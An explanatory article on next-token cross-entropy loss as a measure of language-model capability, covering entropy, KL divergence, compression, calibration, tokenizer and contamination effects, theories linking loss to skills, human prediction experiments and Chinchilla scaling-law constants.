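# Cross-entropy loss as a measure of language-model capability, and its limits after preference tuning

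## What next-token loss measures

Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A lower loss means the model gave more probability, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. Developers train models by reducing this loss. Researchers also use it to compare finished models and to forecast the gains from larger training runs, and some 2026 proposals would make it a shared measure of progress at the leading laboratories.

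### Tokens, probabilities and training

A language model predicts tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Before training starts, the developers fix a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens from a set vocabulary. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that the small open model OLMo 2 1B has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and that one of its tokens covers 4.79 characters of English web text on average. At each position, the model reads the tokens so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, with the probabilities adding up to 1. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris", some to words such as "a" and "located", and very little to each of the other tokens.

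In pretraining, developers run the model over web pages, books and code, often totaling trillions of tokens. After each batch, they adjust the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to raise the probability it assigns to the tokens that actually came next. The resulting base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

Most people use only models that have been trained further after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning is more next-token training, this time on example answers. Preference tuning trains the model to give answers that people, or a stand-in for people, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and training raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains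 on the compared pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Both methods normally penalize the model for moving far from the reference model, which is the version that preference tuning started from. Because preference tuning optimizes for something other than next-token prediction, published loss figures mostly describe base models.

### Cross-entropy, entropy and KL divergence

For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.61. The unit is the nat. Logarithms to base 2 give bits instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The next-token loss is the average over all N tokens of a test text, which should be text that the model did not see in training:

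loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln q(token | all earlier tokens)

Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities gives the probability it assigns to the complete text, so the summed losses equal the negative logarithm of that probability, as *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) explains. A model with a lower average loss therefore assigns higher probability to whole documents.

Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of 7.4, which is what a model would get by choosing evenly among 7.4 tokens at every step.

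Suppose that at some point in a text, writers continue with "tea" 50% of the time, "coffee" 30% of the time and "water" 20% of the time. A model assigns these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy at this point is the average loss of a predictor that assigns the true probabilities. The cross-entropy is the model's average loss.

| Next token | True probability | Model's probability | Contribution to entropy (nats) | Contribution to cross-entropy (nats) |
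|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.347 | 0.255 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.361 | 0.483 |
| water | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.030 | 1.060 |

The model's perplexity is 2.89, against 2.80 for the true probabilities. The gap of 0.030 nats between the two totals is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the data follow another. Adding and subtracting the same term shows that the split always holds. With p for the true probabilities:

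−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence from text to model

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones everywhere. It is also asymmetric, because the sum weights each token by how often writers use it. The loss is very large when writers use a word to which the model gives almost no probability. Putting a little probability on a word that no writer would use there raises the loss only by leaving slightly less for the words writers do use.

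The true next-token distribution p is unknown for real text. Most long contexts occur only once, so researchers take the negative log-probability the model gave to the token that came next, average it over many positions, and use the result as an estimate of the cross-entropy. This estimates the sum of the entropy and the KL divergence, but not either one separately. A loss of 1.06 could come from a nearly perfect model on text that is hard to predict or from a mediocre model on text that is easy to predict.

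### The part that no model can remove

The entropy term is the irreducible loss. Training cannot remove it because the same text can continue in more than one way. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) using a guessing game. A reader saw a passage up to some point and guessed the next symbol, which was one of the 26 letters or a space, until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the reader got 79 right on the first guess and 8 on the second.

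Shannon then argued that the guess counts hold the same information as the passage, because an exact twin of the reader, making the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from the counts alone. The entropy of the counts therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy of the text. A second formula gives a lower bound, though Shannon proved it only for an ideal guesser. Based on letter frequencies alone, the entropy is 4.03 bits per letter. With about 100 letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

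According to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, the only subject in Shannon's experiment was his spouse. For their own version, they collected 172,954 predictions from 683 online workers on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper bound on the entropy rate of English that they measured directly was 1.41 bits per character, and extrapolating to unlimited context gave about 1.22.

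As *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out, the game also differs from a language model's task because Shannon's readers only had to rank the possible next letters, while a language model has to give each one a probability. In a later experiment, Thomas Cover and Roger King had people assign probabilities too, by betting on the next letter. Their 12 subjects gave upper bounds from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. Ren and colleagues also tried the betting version, but most of their workers gave up before the end.

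Language models can carry out the betting version of Shannon's guessing game without fatigue and with far more context than people can use. Their loss is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, so a model with lower loss gives a tighter estimate. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models on English web text and found losses within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters of context. The losses kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Losses on poetry were clearly higher and did seem to reach a plateau, although the models' training data may explain part of that contrast. The irreducible loss of English therefore varies with the kind of text and the amount of context available to the predictor.

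Most estimates of the entropy of text come from curve fitting. Researchers plot loss against model size, fit a power law that flattens out, and take the level at which it flattens as the entropy of the data. The discussion under *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* explains this interpretation. These estimates deserve some suspicion because the level can change with the choice of models. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) scored 80 base models on text published in July 2026. Their fit to all 80 levels off at the equivalent of 0.43 bits per byte of text (a plain English letter is one byte). When they kept only the 20 models that no model of equal or smaller size had beaten, the level dropped to 0.40. The entropy of the text does not depend on which models are included, so at least one of these figures is not the entropy, and quite possibly neither is.

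### Prediction as compression

Shannon's twin example shows that a predictor can compress text, because a good guesser can replace a passage with a shorter record from which the passage can be rebuilt. Arithmetic coding makes this link exact for any model that assigns probabilities. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. In the drinks example, the encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the model's probabilities, so that "tea" gets 0 to 0.6, "coffee" 0.6 to 0.8 and "water" 0.8 to 1. If the next token is "coffee", the encoder keeps 0.6 to 0.8, divides it in proportion to the model's probabilities for the following token, and repeats this to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each token that occurred, which is its probability for the whole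 text.

The encoder stores a binary fraction that picks out this interval. The number of binary digits needed is minus the base-2 logarithm of the interval's width, plus an overhead of at most 2 bits for the entire text. The decoder runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the tokens. The summed loss in bits is therefore almost exactly the size of the compressed file, and the KL divergence is the part of the file that a perfect model would have saved. Conversely, any compressor implies a predictor that assigns probability 2 to the power −L to a text that compresses to L bits.

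Delétang and colleagues tested language models as compressors on the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. Gzip, a standard compression tool, shrank the file to 32.3% of its size. Llama 2 7B, a model Meta released in 2023, shrank it to 8.9%, even though it compressed the file in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes. Gzip reached only 48.1% when limited to chunks of that size.

The decoder needs the model, so a strict count should include the bits that store the parameters, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also mentions. On that count, Llama 2 7B's compressed version of the file is 14 times as large as the original. Loss figures leave the parameters out. That is reasonable for measuring prediction, since the parameters were set before the model was tested on the text, but it means that if a model has memorized the test text, the copy stored in its parameters is not counted.

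### Why log loss favours honest probabilities

Since the KL divergence is zero only for the true probabilities, every other forecast has a higher expected loss. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Accuracy does not have this property. If a second model gives "tea" 0.98 and the other two drinks 0.01 each, its top choice is still "tea", so it is right half the time, as often as a model with the true probabilities. But its expected loss is 2.31 nats instead of 1.03, because its loss is 4.61 nats on every "coffee" or "water".

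Overconfidence of this kind is a failure of calibration, the agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the predictions to which it assigns 80% probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pretraining should produce calibration. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its loss. In the simplest case, where each answer is either right or wrong, the loss would fall from 0.696 to 0.673 nats per question. This adjustment is easy to make, so training that keeps reducing the loss should make it.

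A version of the argument holds even for models that are well short of the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its predicted probabilities would reduce its loss by much. Whether large networks meet that condition has to be tested empirically. Base models usually do look calibrated on the next token, and Nakkiran and colleagues find the same for the meaning of short answers, though reinforcement learning after pretraining tends to undo this calibration.

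Low loss requires both calibration and the ability to tell one context from another. A predictor that ignored the context and always predicted the overall letter frequencies of English would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would still be Shannon's 4.03 bits per letter.

### What makes two figures comparable

A loss figure depends on both the model and the text. In Tan and colleagues' results, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, has a loss of 0.25 bits per byte on C++ code and 0.73 on English fiction. Its loss on code is about a third as high because code is more regular. The choice of text can also reverse a ranking. Gemma 4 31B has a lower loss than a Qwen3.5 model of similar size from Alibaba on fiction (0.73 against 0.78) but a higher loss on mathematics papers (0.48 against 0.46). When a laboratory reports a single figure, that figure depends on the mix of texts used. *Byte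 Language Models* (2026) describes the small validation set for OLMo 3, which contains 18,523 documents from sources including Reddit, Wikipedia, books and program code. Different proportions of these sources would give a different loss.

Loss can even depend on the software that extracted the text from files, because models can pick up that program's quirks during training. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-AI company Magic, compares the company's models with open ones on private code and recent research papers. For this reason, Magic used a different extraction program for the test sets.

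Later tokens are easier to predict because more text precedes them, so a test on long documents gives a lower loss than a test on short ones. On scientific papers, Tan and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B's loss was 0.14 bits per byte lower 16 to 32 kilobytes into a document than 1 to 2 kilobytes in. The size of this drop depends on the model's architecture. RWKV7 7.2B is a recurrent model, which carries what it has read in a memory of fixed size. Its loss was slightly lower than Qwen3 8B's near the start of the papers (by 0.005 bits per byte) but clearly higher further on (by 0.029).

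If a model's context window cuts a document short, the evaluator has to count only the bytes that the model scored. *TokEval* (2026) warns that dividing by the length of the full document makes the loss per byte too low.

Contamination, the presence of test text in the training data, lowers the loss without improving a model's ability to predict new text. One common defence is to test on newly published text, which Tan and colleagues collect for each round of testing. They concede that this reduces the risk without removing it, since new pages may repeat old material and developers' published training cutoffs are incomplete. Another common defence is to remove test documents that overlap with the training data. Magic dropped any test document that shared a stretch of 96 characters with its training data, along with near-duplicates, but it could not check the training data of the rival models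 in its comparison. It is also disputed whether figures from different laboratories can be compared at all.

The last condition concerns the tokenizer, because loss per token depends on how large the tokens are. A long token contains more text and is harder to predict, so a model with long tokens has a higher loss per token on the same document. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) gives the extreme case of an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. Its loss is ln V, which is 6.9 nats for a vocabulary of 1,000 and 11.5 for one of 100,000, so the model with the smaller vocabulary looks far better even though neither has learned anything. A similar distortion occurs across languages. A tokenizer breaks text in a script that was absent from its training data into many tiny pieces, and *Apples to Apples?* (2026) shows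 how the larger token count lowers perplexity for a language that the model does not know.

The usual remedy is bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss per token in nats ÷ ln 2

Suppose that on the same text, model A has a loss of 1.00 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while model B has a loss of 0.80 nats per token and its tokens average 3 bytes. Model A predicts the text better, at 0.361 bits per byte compared with 0.385 for B, even though B's loss per token is 20% lower.

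Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte depends somewhat on the tokenizer, though many papers call it independent. Their untrained models, which spread probability evenly over tokens, still get different scores in bits per byte, and on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores best. The scores differ because developers build vocabularies out of common strings. An even spread over such tokens makes ordinary English more probable than random bytes, and some vocabularies do this better than others. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that if a metric gives the best score only to the true probabilities, and always gives identical predictions identical scores, it cannot always give the same score to two untrained models whose predictions differ.

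How much this matters for trained models is harder to tell. Schaeffer and Koyejo looked at one network that other researchers had trained 85 times on the same documents with different tokenizers. Bits per byte on a benchmark's text correlated only weakly with the benchmark score. The strongest of four correlations was −0.30, on school mathematics problems. But the models were nearly equal in capability, and their scores differed by little more than the noise between runs, so a strong correlation would have been surprising. The safer conclusion is that bits per byte compares a model and its tokenizer as a pair, and that small differences between pairs with different tokenizers are weak evidence of which model is more capable.

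### What the average leaves out

The loss gives every token the same weight, although most tokens carry little information. In a worked solution of 1,000 tokens, a single token might decide whether the answer is right. If a model raises its probability for the correct token from 0.1 to 0.9 and changes nowhere else, it goes from usually wrong to usually right, but its average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. Slightly better prediction of commas could lower the loss by the same amount. Scheibner and colleagues observe that models can predict a larger share of tokens almost with certainty later in a document, so the remaining loss is unevenly spread, and the average does not show which tokens it comes from.

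Next-token loss also mixes the choice of an answer with its wording. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on the correct answer into three parts, which measure how likely the model is to respond with one of the listed options, to pick the right one, and to write it in a particular form. Only the second part bears on whether the answer is correct. They applied the split to 49 trained models with various tokenizers, in sixteen combinations of benchmark, model set and scoring method. In every combination, the choice of option accounted for less than half of the difference in bits per byte. They also prove that when several texts express the same answer, any strictly proper score on the exact text must depend on the wording. A different formula therefore can't remove this dependence while still scoring the exact text and keeping the property that makes the loss reward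 honest probabilities.

The loss scores predictions of text that other people wrote. At each position in the test, the model is given the real preceding text, but in use it has to continue from its own output. Suppose a model is perfect except that at every step it moves 1% of its probability to nonsense. On human text this adds 0.01 nats per token to the loss, which would hardly show on a chart. But when the model writes 300 tokens of its own, it has a 95% chance of producing nonsense at least once, and that nonsense becomes part of the text it continues from. The loss penalizes this flaw so lightly because the KL divergence is asymmetric. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call log loss a coverage metric. A low value shows that the model gives probability to what people write, but is much weaker evidence of what else it gives probability to.

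Cao and colleagues measured how errors build up as base models generate text, using models from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared the loss on human text with the entropy of the models' own writing, which measures how widely the next-token probabilities spread as the model generates. The two would match if a model's uncertainty were right. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from one token to the next, while the entropy of the models' own writing kept rising, a sign that errors were building up. Larger models accumulated errors at about the same rate as smaller ones on Wikipedia passages and short stories. Size helped noticeably only on programming problems.

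## Why lower loss tends to bring broader capability

Models with lower loss usually do better on most tasks, even though loss is an average that leaves out a lot. Pretraining does not optimize for any of those tasks, so the link needs explaining. The explanations range from thought experiments to theorems, and some establish much more than others.

### Predicting text takes knowledge of what the text is about

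Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made a widely read version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. What people write depends on facts, logic, causes and other people's motives, so once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can lower its loss further only by learning something about what produced the text. For example, it must learn that ice cream stays frozen in a freezer to predict what happens to it there, and it must infer something about what each guest wants to predict what happens at a dinner party full of schemers.

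Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a shorter example in a talk with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). When the detective in a novel is about to name the culprit on the last page, a reader who can predict the name has understood the plot.

Branwen argues that a model can reach low loss by memorizing only until it runs out of capacity. A network that adds by lookup needs an entry for each pair of numbers it meets, and there are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The rule for addition stays the same size however many pairs appear. The lookup table is the simpler solution for a small training set, but once the set is large enough the rule is simpler, and training should eventually favour it.

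Some evidence suggests that training a model to predict text can teach it things nobody set out to teach. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Sutskever recalled that one of its neurons came to track whether a review was positive or negative. He also pointed out that models trained only on text learn that red is closer to orange than to blue.

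But training can also miss a skill that would lower the loss, so the argument from prediction doesn't show that a model will learn every skill that training rewards. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a puzzle in which several paths leave one starting point and the model has to write down the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because the model has to look ahead to see which path ends at the goal. During training, the model is shown the correct earlier steps when it predicts each later one, so it can get the later steps right by continuing along the same path. It learns this shortcut, which leaves too little signal to teach it to look ahead. A Transformer (the design behind most language models) and Mamba, a newer alternative, both ended up guessing the first step.

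Another objection is that pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, which is not always true. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) considers the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", where alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Even a model that had worked out the solution should not give it if the goal is to predict the text, because pages that raise the subject nearly always treat it as unsolved. On this view, models at first become more truthful as they get better at prediction, but later gains come from modelling people's errors more precisely.

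Sutskever had already replied to a similar worry in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. He argued that a good enough predictor has learned how people's traits shape what they do, so a user could ask it what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person exists. The essay objects to such prompts because, on today's internet, a page that opens by claiming to come from a wiser source is most likely an eccentric forum post or a discussion of prompting. Neither side has a proof. The essay's objection applies more strongly to what a base model writes by default than to what it has learned, and the essay allows that models may hold discoveries that prompting alone does not bring out.

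### Why late gains may matter more than early ones

Branwen also sketches the order in which a model learns. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 256 possible bytes has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning letter frequencies lowers this to about 5 bits, spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4, and which words go together to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. These figures are rough illustrations, not measurements from a training run, but the reasoning behind the order is sound. The model learns common patterns sooner than rare ones because they give it more examples to learn from and reduce the loss more.

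The reductions in average loss quickly become very small. Branwen's example is a sentence about someone called Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things". Guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit to a model's loss, or 0.014 bits per character over the full 73-character sentence. If 1% of tokens need reasoning and the loss on them falls from 2 nats to 1, the typical probability of the right token rises from 14% to 37%, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.01 nats. In the detective novel, guessing among ten equally likely suspects adds 2.3 nats to the total loss, or 0.00002 nats per token over a book of 120,000 tokens.

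Branwen concludes that the last reductions in loss require the deepest understanding. He puts human text prediction at about 0.7 bits per character and argues that a model that matched it would have to understand more or less everything that people understand. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* makes the more modest claim that small late improvements in loss could be disproportionately valuable.

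The weak point of this argument is the assumption that predicting difficult words requires reasoning. Much of what a model still gets wrong late in training is trivia, such as rare names, dates and the habits of particular writers. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) discusses an analysis of reading times in which models predicted proper names much better than human readers did, and the gap was wider for larger models. At least part of the improvement from scale therefore comes from remembering names better.

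The human benchmark of 0.7 is also doubtful. It is near the bottom of Shannon's range and well below the estimate from Ren and colleagues' much larger experiment. Gemma 4 31B already came close to 0.7 on new English fiction in Tan and colleagues' tests. The comparison is loose because the texts differ, but if a mid-sized open model can get that close, a score of 0.7 probably does not indicate full human understanding.

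### How small gains per token multiply

Token probabilities multiply, so small differences in loss build up over a long answer. A model with a loss of 0.02 nats per token on a 200-token solution gives that solution a probability of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. Halving the loss raises this to 13.5%.

| Loss per token (nats) | Probability of a 200-token solution | Probability of a 1,000-token solution |
|---|---|---|
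| 0.02 | 1.8% | 0.0000002% |
| 0.01 | 13.5% | 0.005% |
| 0.005 | 36.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 81.9% | 36.8% |

Compounding could explain why a model that seems unable to do a long task can often do it after a modest fall in loss. The arithmetic is exact, but the effect matters in practice only where the model is already nearly certain of most tokens, so it applies less widely than one might infer from the table. A fall of 0.01 nats per token multiplies the probability of any 200-token text by 7.4. If the loss starts at 1 nat per token, which is more typical of ordinary prose, the probability rises from e⁻²⁰⁰ to e⁻¹⁹⁸, and the model will never write that text either way.

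The table also gives the probability of only one exact text. Most problems have many correct solutions, so the chance of a right answer is higher than the table shows, and higher still if the model can correct its own mistakes. However, a model that gets better only at predicting the wording assigns a higher probability to the exact solution without being more likely to answer correctly.

### What theorems can guarantee

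Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, prove a link between loss and one kind of task, sorting texts into two classes. They start from the observation that many such tasks are sentence completions in disguise. To find out whether a film review is positive, one can add "This movie is" and check whether the model prefers words like "good" or words like "boring". They call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it well. For a model whose loss is within ε nats of the entropy, they show that

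classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here τ is the classification loss that would remain if the classifier had the true probabilities, and B limits the weight it can give any one word. The number γ, at most 1, measures how well the general text covers the task's text. It is 0.001 if film reviews make up a thousandth of the general text. The hinge loss, a common choice of classification loss, is never below the error rate, and a classifier that ignores the text can always get a hinge loss of 1.

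The proof has three steps. First, a small excess loss means that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones on average. Second, when the probabilities are close, the model's weighted sum is close to the true one. Third, moving from general text to the task's text multiplies the squared error by at most 1/γ, because in the worst case all of the model's errors fall on film reviews.

Example values show how loose the bound is. With ε = 0.01, B = 1 and γ = 1, the second term is 0.14, a useful guarantee. But if the telling words have a total probability of only 10%, B has to be about 10 for the classifier to work at all, and the term rises to 1.4, which is worse than the loss of a classifier that ignores the text. Lowering γ to 0.001 multiplies the term by about another 32. Saunshi and colleagues accept that the worst case is pessimistic and prove a tighter version for errors that are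 spread more evenly. Even then, nobody can measure ε for real text, because the entropy is unknown. The theorem shows that a low enough loss must help on natural tasks, but it doesn't show that any real model has reached that loss.

Their experiments support the completion idea better than the bound does. A simple classifier given only a small GPT-2 model's probabilities for 30 or fewer chosen words classified 82.6% of film-review sentences correctly, or 85.4% with a prompt added. A classifier given all of the model's internal features, without a prompt, reached 87.5%.

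Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) assumes that each piece of text uses a few skills drawn at random from a long list, and that a model's excess loss tracks how often it fails comprehension questions about the text. If skills are spread randomly across texts, a model that fails on few texts cannot be bad at many skills. The paper extends this argument to combinations of skills by joining k random pieces of text. The model fails on the joined piece at most k times as often as on a single one, so if its excess loss falls by a factor of k, it should be as good at groups of k skills as it used to be at single skills.

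This would help explain how models handle combinations of skills too numerous to have all appeared in training. But the explanation depends heavily on its assumptions. Nobody has the list of skills, skills do not occur at random in real texts, and the assumed link between loss and comprehension is close to what needs explaining.

### Sudden jumps behind a smooth average

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) explains how loss can fall smoothly while skills arrive suddenly. It assumes that knowledge and skills come in separate units, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks, that models learn the most frequently needed units first, and that these frequencies follow a power law. If predicting text requires the k-th unit with a frequency proportional to k to the power −(1 + α), and each missing unit adds a fixed amount of loss wherever it is needed, then a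 model with the first n units has an excess loss roughly proportional to n to the power −α. This is a power law, like the loss curves that researchers see in practice.

If α = 1 and each missing unit adds 1 nat of loss wherever it is needed, a model with the first 10 units has an excess loss of 0.058 nats per token. The excess falls to 0.0060 with 100 units and 0.0006 with 1,000. The loss curve does not show when the model learns any one skill. Learning the 1,000th unit takes the model from complete failure to success at one skill, but lowers the average loss by only 0.0000006 nats per token.

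Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of many small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while the overall loss fell smoothly. In real language models, however, the loss dropped sharply at a certain model size on some tokens but fell gradually on others, perhaps because those tokens depend on several units at once. The idea that language breaks up into such units remains a hypothesis. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) also traces scaling laws to the data, arguing that natural datasets are full of ever rarer features that any good learner picks up in turn.

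Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, describes overall accuracy as a weighted sum of accuracy on individual abilities. Grammar and knowledge each have a weight of 0.001, mathematics 0.0001 and spatial reasoning 0.000001. If overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, some of these abilities may have improved sharply while others did not change.

Even if the quantization model is right, the loss does not show which skill a language model will learn next. Under its assumptions, the order depends on how often the training text calls for each skill, which has little to do with how useful the skill is. A language model learns an important skill late if it is rare in the text, and learning it barely lowers the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the related argument that averaging token losses obscures the signal, and proposes forecasting task scores from the individual losses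 instead.

### People are worse at this than small models

People are worse than even small language models at predicting the next token, which suggests that loss doesn't measure human-like ability. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people with an online game in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. Sixty players, paid $30 an hour, worked through random passages from web pages, guessing the most likely next token at each position and then seeing the real one. They got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, with about a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. Practice did not help much. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

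The players were handicapped by not having studied how the tokenizer splits words, and the gap narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words. Five hours is also very little practice compared with the years people put into chess or Go.

Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second game to estimate human perplexity, because a player's top guess doesn't reveal the probabilities they would give other tokens. Nobody can write out 50,000 probabilities, so 54 players saw a prompt and two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), and chose how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used the ratios between these probabilities to estimate the probability players would have given the real token. The players' estimated perplexity was higher, and therefore worse, than GPT-2 small's.

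This second result is weaker than the first. It covers only 120 prompts, the players had only 11 settings, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, so part of the gap may come from people's difficulty with percentages.

People still wrote far more coherently than GPT-2. Writing requires only one good continuation, while prediction requires assigning a probability to every plausible one, including names and facts that most readers have never seen. Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage in prediction to data and memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. Models can also retain a passage after a few exposures and access thousands of earlier words without loss of detail.

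Oh and Linzen also report that in earlier studies, models with lower loss better predicted how long people take to read each word, but in studies from about 2022 onward, which used stronger models, lower loss went with worse predictions. Loss is therefore a poor measure of how humanlike a model is. This doesn't contradict the narrower claim that lower loss tends to bring more skills, since a model's memory and reasoning can improve at the same time.

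### Turning loss into the length of text a judge needs

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, relate loss to human ability in another way. They work out how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's, instead of comparing people and models as predictors. In this method, known as the Direct Approach, they assume that a model whose work nobody can tell from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert.

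An ideal judge knows the probabilities that both the model and human writers give to each token. When the text is human, each token gives this judge, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the model's excess loss. Starting from even odds, the judge needs about 1.76 nats of evidence on average to reach 90% confidence, so

tokens needed ≈ slowdown × 1.76 / excess loss in nats per token

The slowdown factor accounts for human judges missing most of the evidence. With an excess loss of 0.01 nats, an ideal judge needs about 176 tokens. A person who is 50 times slower needs about 8,800, roughly the length of a scientific paper.

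Barnett and Besiroglu then use a published scaling law, which gives loss as a function of model size and training data, to convert this length into computing power. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett gives a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 arithmetic operations to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy with 2022 algorithms, and an upper bound of about 10^40. The range is wide because the main inputs are guesses. The paper's middle 70% range is about 10 to 290 for the slowdown and about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length of text required. Experiments with human judges could narrow the range for the slowdown. Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting such systems, but hoped it could still be a better starting point than existing models.

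The formula also needs the entropy of the text, which Barnett and Besiroglu take from the level at which the fitted scaling curve flattens out. Tan and colleagues' fits showed that this level can shift with the choice of models. When the model wrote the text, evidence of that builds up at the rate of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which the loss does not measure. For example, a model that is perfect except for putting 1% of its probability on nonsense has an excess loss of 0.01 nats. By the formula, a human judge would need 8,800 tokens to identify the model, but an attentive reader would do so at the first nonsense word, after about 100 tokens on average.

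Readers of Barnett's post also objected that important new papers go beyond all earlier ones, so a model that imitates existing papers perfectly may only rehash known results. Barnett replied that the aim was to measure reliable thinking over long stretches of text, and that models already produced some novel work. Readers also noted that research involves running experiments, and Barnett agreed that good reasoning on paper might not have a large scientific or economic effect straight away. Another reader pointed out that AI laboratories have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they could get. If later models train mostly on other kinds of text, their overall loss could keep falling while they get no better at science.

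## How loss maps onto task scores

Before paying for a large training run, laboratories usually forecast how well the model will answer questions, solve problems and write code in two steps. They use small training runs to estimate how loss falls as models and datasets grow, then use the small models' scores to estimate how task performance changes as loss falls. Combining the two curves gives a predicted score for the large model. The first curve is fairly dependable when extrapolated over moderate distances, but the second is often less dependable.

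### From model size and data to loss

The best-known formula for the first step comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The middle term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the last term is the extra loss from too little training text. The researchers trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the five constants to their final losses.

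The published Chinchilla constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a chart in the original paper, refitted the formula, and got a clearly better match with different constants. The original team had averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop before it found the best fit. The original paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

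| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | Predicted loss for Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 |
| Original fit, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 |

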